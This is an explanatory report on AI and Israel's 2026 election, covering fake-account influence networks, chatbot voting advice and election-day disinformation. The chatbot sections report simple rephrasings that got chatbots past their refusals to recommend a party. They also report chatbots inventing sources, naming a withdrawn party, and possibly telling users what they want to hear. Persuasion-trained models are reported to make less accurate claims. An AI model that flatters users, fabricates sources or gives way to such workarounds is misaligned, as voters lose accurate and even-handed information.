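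The next step is to gather an audience, often with very little political content. In spring 2025, someone launched a set of pages for conservative and traditional Israelis. The pages posted Shabbat greetings, AI-generated pictures of soldiers and farmers, and fake funerals of fallen troops, according to The Times of Israel's *'Be suspicious of all the content on your feed'*. Fact-checkers have nothing to dispute in a Shabbat greeting. JNS's *Fake accounts run by Iran seek to sow discord among Israelis* describes profiles that vanished for months and then came back, some with new names. FakeReporter thought their operators had shut them down to avoid detection.

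The networks then amplify the message. One account posts it, and others like the post, reword it or praise it in the comments until a rare opinion looks common. According to an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, summarised in Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026), the operators often pick something Israelis are already saying and have thousands of fake accounts repeat it. They need real users to join in, because real users have friends who trust them.

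In the last step, once a page has followers, its operators can switch to posting political messages, or wait for a critical moment and then spread false information. FakeReporter calls such accounts "sleeper cells". Not every network goes through all four steps in order, and Rebecca Elia's profile was openly political.

### What AI adds

Ifrah (2026), in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, reported for the news agency AFP that large language models can write targeted posts in flawless Hebrew within seconds and at very little cost. This matters more in Israel than in an English-speaking country because few people outside Israel write Hebrew well, so clumsy grammar used to be a useful sign of a foreign account. AI can also word the same message in many ways, which makes copied comments harder to spot, and it can generate a fake face, which investigators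 can't trace to a real person.

AI doesn't give an account 45 mutual friends or years of history, and it didn't create the anger over the draft or 7 October that these networks exploited. Some large operations hardly need AI. In September 2024, Iran and Hezbollah sent Israelis about 5 million text messages falsely ordering them to enter a shelter, according to a state audit that Feuer cites. Isnad, a pro-Hamas network that uses fake Israeli profiles, relies on real users in Arab countries, according to Ynet's *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew*. Those users may well translate their posts with AI, but fluent Hebrew wouldn't prove that they do.

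### The fan group for Naama Lazimi

Naama Lazimi, a Knesset member from the Democrats, became suspicious of a Facebook group for her supporters, which had thousands of Israeli members, and asked the watchdog FakeReporter to investigate. FakeReporter concluded that an Iranian operator posing as an Israeli had created the group and was using it to post inflammatory material. It made the group its main example in a warning to all Knesset members, according to Ynet's *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. The article refers to elections "next year", so the warning probably dates from late 2025. Lazimi had repeatedly asked Meta to remove the group and had alerted the National Cyber Directorate, but it was still active.

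The link to Iran later looked less certain. On 22 October 2026, Mako reported on "Miriam Kozak", a false profile that had run a Facebook group supporting Lazimi, presumably the same group. Mako described the profile as entirely foreign but only possibly Iranian. It had more than 20,000 followers on X, where its posts had millions of views. X removed it only in mid-October, after FakeReporter complained.

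Mako also reported that the group had posted inflammatory content made with AI. This is the clearest reported use of AI in a foreign network that posed as a politician's supporters, although Mako doesn't explain how anyone established that AI was used. FakeReporter's original warning was much broader, describing foreign networks "built on artificial intelligence".

### "Daniel Omer" and the Ceaușescus

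An X account under the name "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife, Sara, surrounded by menacing soldiers. The caption said the couple would end up like the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife, both shot by soldiers in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters shared the post widely as evidence of incitement against him.

FakeReporter told AFP that the account appeared to be linked to an Iranian operation, but AFP's report includes no evidence that would let a reader check this. The report also doesn't establish that AI made the picture. Ordinary photo editing could have produced the same scene.

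The account, which may have been Iranian, posted an image threatening the prime minister, and his own supporters spread the threat as something the Israeli left had said. FakeReporter says nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns it identified got some of their material into the Israeli media as genuine information.

Exposing such accounts can also do harm, because once Israelis know that some of the angriest voices online are fake, they can dismiss real critics as Iranian bots. *A Conceptual Failure*, from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, argues that foreign campaigns usually achieve their aim only after someone exposes them. That seems too strong, since "Miriam Kozak" had plenty of time to do harm while people still believed she was real.

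### How good is the evidence against each country?

The case against Iran is the strongest. *How Iran is preparing to influence Israel's elections* (Citrinowicz, 2026) cites the head of the Shin Bet, David Zini, who told a Knesset committee that Iranian operations had already begun. FakeReporter also attributes most of the foreign campaigns it has found to Iran. These sources are not fully independent, because Citrinowicz co-wrote an INSS survey, published shortly before the vote, that used FakeReporter's records. Outsiders rarely see the technical evidence, so they have to trust the investigators.

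Most of the networks in the FakeReporter study that Feuer describes attacked the right-wing government, but Iran wasn't necessarily trying to make the opposition win. According to Mako's summary, the INSS survey concluded that most foreign activity began before the campaign and was meant to damage Israelis' trust in their institutions and one another. Changing votes was at most a secondary aim. This would fit a later Haaretz report, relayed by Radio Farda, that fake Iranian accounts encouraged support for Netanyahu on election day.

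The survey covered two other foreign actors and found no evidence that the three coordinated their work in Israel. One was Isnad, whose origins are fairly well established. It presents itself as a grassroots movement, and AFP reports that an exiled Egyptian activist founded it. Siman-Tov (2025) says in *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* that it aims to help Hamas by making criticism of the war look as if it came from Israelis. During the fighting with Iran in June 2025, Isnad spread doctored pictures of burning buildings. They may have been made with AI, but the word "doctored" doesn't establish that.

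The other was Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating European news sites. The Israeli think tank JISS described a Russian campaign that, early in the run-up to the election, published material as if Netanyahu's rivals had written it. The campaign seemed to have attracted little attention, and nothing reported about it shows that AI was involved.

The claim about Turkey is the weakest. In July, unnamed senior security officials told The Jerusalem Post that Turkey was trying to interfere through social media. They didn't identify any accounts, platforms or organisations, say whether the Turkish government was directing the activity, or mention AI. They may have had good intelligence, but outsiders can't test the claim.

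On 22 October, five days before the vote, the Shin Bet announced that it had identified and removed several accounts belonging to a foreign influence campaign. It didn't name any countries, according to *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026). The announcement is good evidence that the agency considered the accounts foreign, but it doesn't show who ran them or whether they used AI.

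Kan's investigation suggested a far bigger problem. An American company had examined about 55,000 profiles in Israeli political discussions and classified tens of thousands of them as bots, or accounts run by software. If that means at least 20,000, the company classified more than a third of the profiles as bots. The summary by Israel National News doesn't name the company or explain how it chose the profiles. If it started with suspicious discussions, the share isn't a good estimate for Israeli political discussion online as a whole. Bots also don't need generative AI, since a simple program can post prepared comments.

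Israelis may have redirected a foreign influence operation at voters at home. On 22 October, Haaretz reported that dozens of bots built to undermine the Iranian government were promoting Netanyahu and Likud and warning against Eisenkot and Bennett. Al Jazeera's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026), which the Dominican Republic Post republished, repeats this but does not say who controlled the bots or whether they used AI. Bots that support a party could be run by the party, by an admirer or by an opponent trying to discredit it.

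### Nobody was in charge of the response

The state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, who audits the Israeli government, warned about poor preparation in a speech in December 2025. He published his full report, *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), on 7 July. It found that, as of March 2026, Israel had no comprehensive national policy on foreign influence online and had put no authority in charge of dealing with it. Most preparations took place only shortly before elections, although sleeper accounts need months or years to build an audience.

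INSS explains how this happened. The Shin Bet looks for hostile actors but works in secret, the National Cyber Directorate handles the technology, and the Justice Ministry deals with legislation. Foreign operators also pose as party activists, so finding them requires watching Israeli politics closely, which security agencies in a democracy are rightly reluctant to do.

Englman recommended a coordinating body under the Prime Minister's Office, which INSS called a correct and necessary step. The work does need coordination, but this body would report to a politician who is usually a candidate, and it would have to decide which of his critics were real.

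The finding describes the situation in March, and the agencies were working together by the autumn. The Shin Bet consulted state prosecutors and the Central Elections Committee before it removed the accounts in October. But "Miriam Kozak" stayed on X until a private watchdog complained, less than two weeks before the vote.

### Networks inside Israel

Before the election, more Israelis expected interference from domestic actors than from abroad. In a 2025 survey, 58% of Jewish and 51% of Arab respondents thought it fairly or very likely that domestic actors would try to distort the results, compared with 50% and 47% for outside actors (cited in Shapira and Lurie, *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections*, 2026).

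FakeReporter found a small domestic network of fake profiles that promoted a Likud primary candidate in Facebook groups for Jerusalem residents. One profile would recommend her, and others would quickly add enthusiastic comments. She lost. Most of the profiles had been set up shortly before the primaries, had almost no genuine friends and used AI-generated pictures, according to Ynet's *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations*. Ynet doesn't report who ran them.

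The fake profiles that promoted Itamar Ben-Gvir's party, Otzma Yehudit, formed a more ambitious network. According to Ettinger, FakeReporter linked it to the office of the party's campaign manager, Ofer Rosenbaum. The fake profiles were all connected to a few genuine accounts with direct links to the campaign. This attribution is more specific than most of the foreign ones, because others can check connections between accounts, but it doesn't prove who ordered or paid for the work.

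The network spent much of its effort attacking Netanyahu's other allies. When Bezalel Smotrich campaigned on expanding Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, the profiles answered with comments such as "Voters aren't buying this bluff". Smotrich and Ben-Gvir were competing for many of the same far-right voters, so attacking Smotrich made sense for Otzma Yehudit. The profiles also called the staff of the pro-Netanyahu Channel 14 "Netanyahu's mercenaries" after the channel criticised Ben-Gvir.

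FakeReporter concluded that the faces were AI-made, but only suspected that AI was also producing the replies. It suspected this because the replies were so uniform and repeated one or two ideas in many variations. A language model could easily produce such comments, but so could a few people with a list of talking points.

In August, Boaz Balat, head of the police investigations and intelligence division, wrote to Israeli companies that promote clients on social media. Some firms in this business sell followers and likes or use invented people to attack a client's rivals. Balat told the companies to watch for clients who hid their identity or paid through shell companies, and for requests to run large numbers of accounts or get around a platform's safeguards. He warned that a company could be legally liable if it kept working for a client after serious suspicions arose. The letter covered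 paid deception whether or not it involved AI.

The approach was sensible, since a few suppliers are easier to reach than thousands of fake profiles. But it depended on the companies turning away paying customers, and a party that ran its accounts from its own office wouldn't need a supplier.

Two days before the vote, the police announced that they had gotten two networks removed from X and Facebook. Turgeman (2026) reports in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* that a unit called Matzpen had been monitoring domestic activity for six months. The police listed misleading AI videos, false profiles and forged statements among the methods that domestic groups were using, but they didn't say that the two removed networks had used AI.

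Investigators admitted that they could identify and disrupt only a small proportion of the people and networks involved, and a network with careless AI portraits is easier to catch than one with well-made accounts. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common AI was. The police said they were concentrating on stopping harmful activity rather than finding and prosecuting everyone responsible. That was reasonable in the last days of a campaign, but police officials thought this activity would continue until the people behind it feared large fines or prison.

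## Did voters ask chatbots whom to vote for?

Some Israelis asked chatbots whom to vote for, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Journalists kept repeating that a quarter of the public did, but that figure came out two months before the vote and included people who were only considering it. The advice also depended heavily on which chatbot a voter used. When a journalist gave four leading chatbots the same set of political views, they put three different parties first.

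### What the survey counted

The Israel Internet Association, the non-profit that runs the .il web domain, published its survey on 30 August. According to JNS's *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*, the polling company Geocartography questioned 1,005 internet users aged 18 and over, a sample meant to represent both Jewish and Arab Israelis, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The survey left out people who don't use the internet, many of whom are ultra-Orthodox.

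Press reports paraphrased the survey question and did not say when the interviews took place. The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows* gives the fullest version, reporting that 25% were "positively considering" or intended to use AI tools "or another online service" to help them decide. That wording also covers people who planned to use online quizzes that match voters with parties, which existed long before chatbots, and people who only wanted to look up a party's position on the draft.

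The 25% may not come from the August questionnaire. The Post introduces it as "another" survey finding, and a ynet column linked it to the association's 2026 survey of social media use. If the column is right, people may have answered well before the campaign got under way.

The share of voters who actually asked a chatbot whom to vote for was probably well below a quarter. It could in principle have been higher, because people who weren't considering it in August could still have asked in October.

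### How many people really asked?

No survey taken after the vote seems to have asked Israelis whether they consulted chatbots about whom to vote for. The closest is a study of how Israelis use AI, reported on 19 November by Trabelsi Hadad (2026) in *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד* ("78% ask about health, only 25% write code"). Its headline findings are about other uses, but they include the relevant figure that only about 38% of people check AI's answers against other sources. Most Israelis could have asked a chatbot, since 88% of them used ChatGPT by 2026, more than used Instagram, according to CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram*.

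Surveys abroad suggest that fewer than a quarter of people consult chatbots about elections. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) reported that just before the Dutch election of October 2025, only about 10% of more than 1,000 people surveyed thought they were likely to ask an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues, while 77% thought it unlikely. In the United States, a Pew survey from October 2026 found that about 8% of people used chatbots for election information, and that 40% of those, or about 3% of the public, asked for a voting recommendation.

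If Israelis had asked chatbots whom to vote for at the American rate, about 180,000 voters would have done so. That is roughly the number of votes a party needed to enter the Knesset, although the recommendations would have been spread over several parties. The true Israeli figure may well be higher, since only about half of American adults use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

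Israel has no survey like the one the British government's AI Security Institute ran after the general election of July 2024. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. This weakens the case that Israel was first in this respect. Looking up information is not the same as asking whom to vote for, but the Israeli survey didn't separate the two either.

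### Four chatbots, three parties

In *רגע לפני הקלפי* ("Just before the polling booth"), a ynet article from two days before the vote, Kahan (2026) described an experiment that gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questionnaire about a voter's positions and asked for a recommendation. The voter wanted a firm security policy combined with a regional settlement, a free economy, separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government.

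The chatbots handled a field of 38 lists fairly well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all picked the same three parties, Yashar, Together and Liberman's Yisrael Beytenu, and could distinguish a party's promises from its record in office. But they ranked the parties differently, and Grok left out Yisrael Beytenu.

The Taiwanese news site yam News summarised what appears to be the same experiment and included a second voter, who was firmly on the right. He wanted Hamas destroyed and supported a free market, a stronger Jewish identity for the state and the judicial reform.

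| Chatbot | Secular voter who wants a broad government | Voter firmly on the right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yashar first | Likud, Religious Zionist Party, Otzma Yehudit |
| Claude | Yashar first | At one point Blue and White, which had withdrawn |
| Gemini | Together, with a "92%" match | Together in third place |
| Grok | The Democrats first | Likud, Religious Zionist Party, Otzma Yehudit |

The disagreement over the first voter is less serious than it looks, because all four chatbots recommended parties that wanted to replace Netanyahu and so agreed on the main issue of the election. The choice among these parties still mattered, since Bennett later turned against Eisenkot's plan for a government. Grok's recommendation of the Democrats is the hardest to defend, because they are a left-wing party and the voter had asked for a free economy.

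Claude's mistake about Blue and White was the most obvious error, but probably not the most harmful. Israelis vote by putting a party's paper slip in an envelope, so a voter who followed Claude's advice would have found at the polling station that Blue and White had no slip. Gemini's ranking of Together in third place is more likely to have gone unnoticed. That ranking isn't absurd, given Bennett's background on the nationalist right, but acting on it would have moved a vote from one bloc to the other.

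Kahan's explanation is that language models work with probabilities and give each word in a question a different weight. That is plausible, but a comparison between four products can't confirm it, because they also differ in their training and in the web pages they find. Chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the same chatbot can give different answers to two people with identical views. To separate these causes, someone would have to change one detail at a time and repeat each question many times.

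Miyazaki and Hall tested five models on Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. They invented voters who differed in gender, region and type of area, gave them 25 different combinations of policy views, and collected 36,300 answers. Policy views affected the recommendations far more than the other traits. Left-leaning views led all five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, out of eleven parties. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary of the study, attributes this result to which sources the models could access.

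### A refusal that didn't last

Many voters who asked outright would have got a polite refusal. Keren Shahar tested the same four chatbots for a ynet column on 3 October, *אפילו הצ'אט מתחנף אליי בשביל הצבעה* ("Even the chatbot is sucking up to me for a vote"), and found that they rarely named a party on brand-new accounts. Two of them at least sometimes invented political questionnaires and indices, with links that were broken or led to unrelated articles.

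Her own ChatGPT account held months of her drafts and work questions. ChatGPT first told her that it couldn't give a personal voting recommendation. When she asked it to answer based on what it knew about her, it named Yair Golan's party, the Democrats, citing liberal values, civil rights and social democracy. She had never told it how she votes. She then had friends and colleagues put the same questions to their own accounts, and the chatbots were again more likely to recommend a party once they had enough history with the user.

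One extra sentence was therefore enough to turn a refusal into a recommendation. Pavel Israelsky, a founder of the Israeli company Chatoptic, told The Times of Israel about another way to get around a refusal. In *AI chatbots are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear*, he said that ChatGPT and Gemini blocked the question "Who should I vote for?" but named parties when asked for examples of those that put the cost of living first.

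Chatoptic created 26 imaginary Israelis, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab voters, and used them to question five chatbots. It published the results on an online dashboard. The company normally measures how visible brands are in chatbots' answers, so it benefits if people believe that those answers influence decisions. This doesn't invalidate the test, but the sample is small, and the company itself chose the imaginary voters' fears and wishes.

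How often chatbots refuse also varies by product. In a Spanish test by the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), ChatGPT made a recommendation in 43% of cases and Grok in 36%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity refused more than 90% of the time. Yet Gemini gave ynet's voter a 92% match, so a company's general policy evidently doesn't reliably predict what a particular voter will get.

### How stated views become a party

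Suppose the secular voter from ynet's experiment types in her positions. The chatbot combines her message with anything it has stored about her from earlier conversations. It may search the web and read some of the pages it finds. Then it writes an answer piece by piece, choosing words that fit her message, any pages it read and the patterns it learned in training.

A chatbot can give a percentage without calculating how well a party fits the voter, even if the figure looks like a score from a traditional voting quiz, as Gemini's 92% does. Those quizzes use a fixed formula to compare the voter's answers with each party's answers to the same questions.

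Even a chatbot that did the sum properly would have to decide how much each issue counts. In this invented example, three parties get marks out of ten for how well they match the voter on security, the economy, and religion and state:

| Party | Marks (security, economy, religion) | Equal weights | Security counts double | Religion counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 5 | 21 | **31** | 26 |
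| B | 6, 9, 7 | **22** | 28 | 29 |
| C | 6, 6, 9 | 21 | 27 | **30** |

Each party comes first once, even though the voter's views and the parties' positions stay the same. If she doesn't say which issue matters most, the chatbot has to infer it, possibly from the order of her list or a strong adjective. This alone could explain why ChatGPT and Gemini ranked the same three parties differently.

The marks can also be wrong. Together and Yashar were both new, so a chatbot that relied on older training material would have little information about either. McQue reported on a test of seven chatbots in the United States, in which 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

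The chatbot may also favor answers the user is likely to agree with. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match their views. This could explain the recommendation Shahar got. If months of chats made her look liberal, naming a liberal party was likely to please her, whether or not she was thinking of switching.

Chatoptic found that 84% of the answers rested on quotations from Israeli news sites and only 4% of the sources were social media. Israelsky argued that this makes manipulation harder, since anyone can create fake posts but only staff can change a news site. That is true of fake accounts, but a campaign can still place stories in friendly media, and a partisan outlet can slant its own coverage. The Japanese result also shows that recommendations can be skewed unintentionally if chatbots can reach some parties'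 material more easily than others'.

The Israeli state itself was paying for this kind of influence abroad. In September 2025 it hired Brad Parscale, who had managed Trump's 2020 campaign, and his work came to include trying to change how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini portray Israel, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). This work was not about which party Israelis should choose, but it shows that people with large budgets believed the method worked.

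A chatbot that accurately matches voters to parties by their views can still give bad advice in Israel, because a vote for a party that falls below the electoral threshold is wasted. Of the 38 lists, 11 won seats. A good adviser would have told voters if their closest match was unlikely to pass the threshold.

Tests elsewhere have found that chatbots tilt politically. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) found that chatbots landed at or left of the centre when they filled in a Danish candidate quiz, and that they recommended some parties to invented voters far more often than others. Grok's choice of the Democrats for ynet's voter and ChatGPT's choice of the same party for Shahar would fit a leftward tilt. But nobody has published an Israeli test on the scale of the Japanese one, and the chatbots mostly recommended right-wing parties to the right-wing voter.

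Israeli officials could do little except issue warnings and requests. On 12 October the acting director-general of the Central Elections Committee told voters not to consult AI about their vote. According to Walla, a senior Committee official also asked technology companies not to give voting recommendations. Brazil's electoral court had gone further and banned chatbots from giving such recommendations. The Internet Association instead advised voters to use chatbots to research and compare parties, but not to ask them "Who should I vote for?"

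People may need the warning because they tend to trust machines on this sort of question. Shahar cites research by Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University, who found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

### Can a conversation with a chatbot change a vote?

Two large sets of experiments, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, suggest that a chatbot can shift people's political opinions when someone has told it to try.

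For the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each person to a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates. People rated the candidates before and after the conversation. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved around 10 points towards that candidate.

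The larger American shift was about four times what earlier studies had measured for campaign adverts, a comparison Ynetnews used in its headline, *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show*. The comparison is fair but easy to misread, because adverts have very small effects. A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale leaves nearly all Trump voters still preferring Trump.

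In the much larger *Science* study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

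Tailoring the arguments to the individual made a difference of less than one percentage point on average. This is evidence against one of the main Israeli fears, that chatbots would win voters over with messages designed for each person's emotions. Most of the persuasion seems to come from factual claims, including false ones.

The experiments don't show that chatbots moved Israeli voters by similar amounts. The researchers told their chatbots to take a side, while OpenAI had told ChatGPT to stay neutral. The participants were also paid to have the conversation and had little reason to break it off. In the *Science* study, they discussed issues, not parties. Most Israelis had also held firm views on Netanyahu for decades, so they were probably harder to persuade about him than about the choice between Yashar and Together, two parties many voters were still getting to know.

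Chatbots can also inform voters. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned roughly as much as people who searched the web themselves.

A chatbot run by a party would come much closer to the conditions studied in *Nature*. In June there were reports that Likud planned to launch one. Anat Ben-David, who leads the Open University project, discussed the idea in The Seventh Eye. She had studied Netanyahu's 2019 Bibi-Bot, which gathered information about users, then repeated political messages to them, then asked them to recruit others. A modern chatbot could do all three at once, identifying a voter's fears from their messages and responding to them immediately.

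It is unclear whether Likud went ahead, and the *Science* results suggest that the tailoring would have added less than Ben-David feared. Her point about enforcement is stronger. Israel's campaign law dates from a time when everyone saw the same posters and a rival party could complain about them. If a chatbot tells each voter something different in private, a rival has nothing public to bring to the Committee.

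## What did FakeReporter find on election day, and does it fit the label?

FakeReporter's findings only partly fit the "AI election" label. About two-thirds of the views it counted were of one AI-made picture of a crowd at an Arab polling station, which was realistic enough for voters to believe. But most of the other items on its list were false rumours that didn't require AI, and the claims that lasted longest after the vote were about fraud at the polls.

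### What the report counted

The watchdog FakeReporter has followed Israelis' move to messaging apps for war news since October 2023, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR). Earlier in the campaign, it mostly investigated who was behind an account, as when it warned about foreign "sleeper cells". On election day, it checked whether particular stories were true, so its report also covers posts the prime minister published under his own name.

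The report came out on 28 October, the day after the vote. Kahan (2026) described it for ynet in *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never existed, ballots that nobody spoiled"). Politicians, influencers and media channels spread the misleading posts, which got more than 3 million views in total.

A view means that a post appeared on a screen. One person who scrolls past it on a phone and again on a laptop can count twice, and a journalist who opens it to debunk it counts too. Some viewers live abroad, and some probably saw the posts only after the polls had closed. The total therefore doesn't show that more than half of the roughly 5.7 million Israelis who cast valid votes saw one of these posts. However, it is unlikely to include screenshots shared in private chats.

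The list isn't a random sample either. The researchers had little more than a day to find and check stories, and those already spreading widely were the easiest to notice. Their report is good evidence that certain false stories spread, but it isn't enough to work out what share of the day's falsehoods involved AI.

Most of the stories either helped Netanyahu's side or made Arab voters and parties look threatening. FakeReporter had also exposed "Daniel Omer", who threatened Netanyahu, and "Miriam Kozak", who ran a fan group for one of his left-wing opponents. Those cases count against the objection, which a Likud supporter might raise, that the pattern reflects the group's politics. Netanyahu's posts were also public, so anyone could see what he had shared.

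### The crowd at the polling station

On election day, Netanyahu used X to share a Channel 14 report about "unusual loads" at polling stations in Arab towns. It came with a picture that seemed to show masses of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab city in Galilee. Coalition politicians such as Almog Cohen and media figures such as Yinon Magal helped spread the post, which got more than 2 million views. Kahan calls it the AI version of "the Arabs are flocking", a reference to Netanyahu's 2015 election-day video.

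FakeReporter's researchers concluded that the picture was entirely fake, made with an AI image generator. The BBC also investigated and found that Netanyahu had used "fake" images to warn of heavy voting for Arab parties, according to Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة"* (2026) ("Netanyahu uses 'fake images'"). It is unclear which technical signs they relied on, or whether the BBC reached its conclusion independently. Netanyahu, Likud and Channel 14 don't seem to have produced an original photograph, which would have been the easiest way to disprove the findings.

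The Joint List had objected while people were still voting. Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) went online at 4:47 p.m. Israeli time, more than five hours before the polls closed. Voters who followed the news could have learned in time that the Joint List disputed the picture, but many who saw Netanyahu's post probably never saw the objection.

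Reports differ on which town the picture was meant to show. Kahan places it in Sakhnin, but EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that Netanyahu described it as a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat. Rahat is a Bedouin city in the Negev desert, about 160 kilometres south of Sakhnin.

Two pictures seem slightly more likely than one picture with two captions. Kahan's article describes only one AI image in detail, but its introduction refers to "images" that the prime minister spread, and Sky News Arabia also uses the plural. However, headlines often use plurals loosely, and the BBC may have counted a reused photograph that Netanyahu shared the same day. If there were two AI pictures, the 2 million views may cover only the one from Sakhnin.

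### A fake picture of a real rise in turnout

The picture was fake, but Arab turnout was unusually high. In a post he called an emergency appeal, Netanyahu urged people to vote Likud, saying that turnout was higher than usual among Arabs and low among right-wing voters. The claim about right-wing voters is doubtful, because turnout across the country was at a record high that afternoon and nobody could know how many of those voters had chosen right-wing parties.

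With turnout that high, a photographer could probably have found a real queue in Sakhnin. This makes the fake harder to correct, because someone who learns that the crowd never existed could easily conclude that the real rise in Arab turnout was invented too.

The Joint List argued that the picture could keep Arab voters at home by making it look as if enough of them had already voted. A Turkish report, Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) ("Joint List accuses Netanyahu of sharing a fake AI-generated image"), went further and said the picture's purpose was to mislead Arab voters. It may have had that effect, but Netanyahu was telling his own supporters to vote Likud, so he was much more likely trying to frighten them into voting.

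Ahmad Tibi, one of the Joint List's leaders, had his own reason to play down Arab turnout. In a video that day, he said it was higher than in the past but still far below turnout in Jewish towns, and that Arab voters could narrow the gap. He may well have been right at that hour, but the gap had almost closed by the end of the day.

### Did the picture need a notice?

Under the July rules, a realistic picture of a crowd at a named polling station needed a notice if it was campaign material. It is less clear whether a television channel's news report counts as campaign material. Netanyahu's post is easier to classify, because a party leader who uses a picture to ask for votes is campaigning.

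It isn't clear whether the Sakhnin picture carried a notice to warn viewers. If it didn't, the Central Elections Committee could do little in the few hours that mattered, given how long its removal orders usually took. Eitan Ginzburg's proposal to immediately remove unlabelled fakes would have suited this case well, because whether the crowd existed is a question of fact.

### The same warning without AI

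Netanyahu's side also spread the message about Arab voters without AI. People drove through Jerusalem in cars flying Likud flags, playing the Islamic call to prayer and telling supporters to vote because "Arabs are voting". Cornwell (2026), in *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election*, attributes this to witnesses and reports that Netanyahu's far-right partners gave similar warnings. Arab politicians called the tactic racist and inflammatory.

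Netanyahu also shared a photograph of Tibi beside a bus, which Tibi had posted days earlier. According to EconoTimes, Netanyahu's post linked the bus to transport for voters and mentioned reports of long queues in Arab towns. The post closely resembles his 2015 warning about buses. The photograph was apparently genuine, so a check for AI would not have flagged it, even though it couldn't show what was happening on election day.

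Unlike a slogan from a loudspeaker on a passing car, which is obviously campaigning, the AI picture looked like evidence. A picture attached to a news report suggests that someone was there with a camera.

### Ordinary false rumours

Netanyahu shared another Channel 14 report, which claimed that people had spoiled right-wing parties' voting slips. It came with a photograph of a crumpled slip and a request that voters check theirs. The post got hundreds of thousands of views.

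The claim is effective because a damaged slip makes voters fear that officials will reject their vote. The Committee replied that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling, and that it was dealing with isolated incidents immediately. Kahan's headline makes this denial sound broader than it was. Someone may have crumpled a few slips, and the photograph may well be genuine. Checking your slip is sensible advice for supporters of any party, but one damaged slip is not evidence of a campaign against the right.

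An anonymous Telegram channel called "Israel News Without Censorship" claimed to its 123,000 followers that senior figures in Ra'am had brought a lorry loaded with 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. Kahan calls this baseless. A lorry would also be an odd choice, because that sum in 200-shekel notes would weigh roughly 40 kilograms and fit in a couple of suitcases.

The X account "Meluchadim News" repeated an already debunked claim that Sheikh Muwafaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze minority, had told the Druze to vote Likud. The claim distorted an old message in which Tarif thanked Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria.

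The Tarif story made the most direct claim of any on the list about how particular people should vote. It resembles the AI video in which Trump endorses Netanyahu in an Israeli market, because both rely on the authority of someone voters respect. But the Tarif story was more deceptive, because it had no krembo or other joke to warn people. Whoever wrote it needed only a real message and a false explanation of what it meant.

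### Shiri Bibas and the Iranian link

FakeReporter also found election-day material that used Shiri Bibas's likeness. Hamas-led attackers abducted Bibas and her two small sons on 7 October 2023, and all three died in captivity. Most Israelis recognise her face from footage of the kidnapping. It is unclear whether any AI was used in the election-day material, or which side it was meant to help. Because her face is so well known, an ordinary photograph could have had much the same emotional effect as a generated one.

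FakeReporter's other finding was a network infrastructure linked to Iran, which Kahan also describes more cautiously as suspected Iranian interference. "Infrastructure" in this kind of work usually means the accounts, websites or servers that an operation uses, none of which requires AI. This may be the same network as the pro-Netanyahu accounts in the Haaretz report, but that's hard to confirm without a list of the accounts.

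### The items side by side

The table also includes the claims about implausible turnout, which FakeReporter warned about in a separate post on 28 October. The last column shows how the July rules apply to each item, given what is known about it. It doesn't show whether anyone attached a notice.

| Item | Made with AI? | Who spread it | Reported reach | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd at a Sakhnin polling station | Yes | Channel 14's report, Netanyahu, Cohen, Magal | Over 2 million views | Yes, as campaign material |
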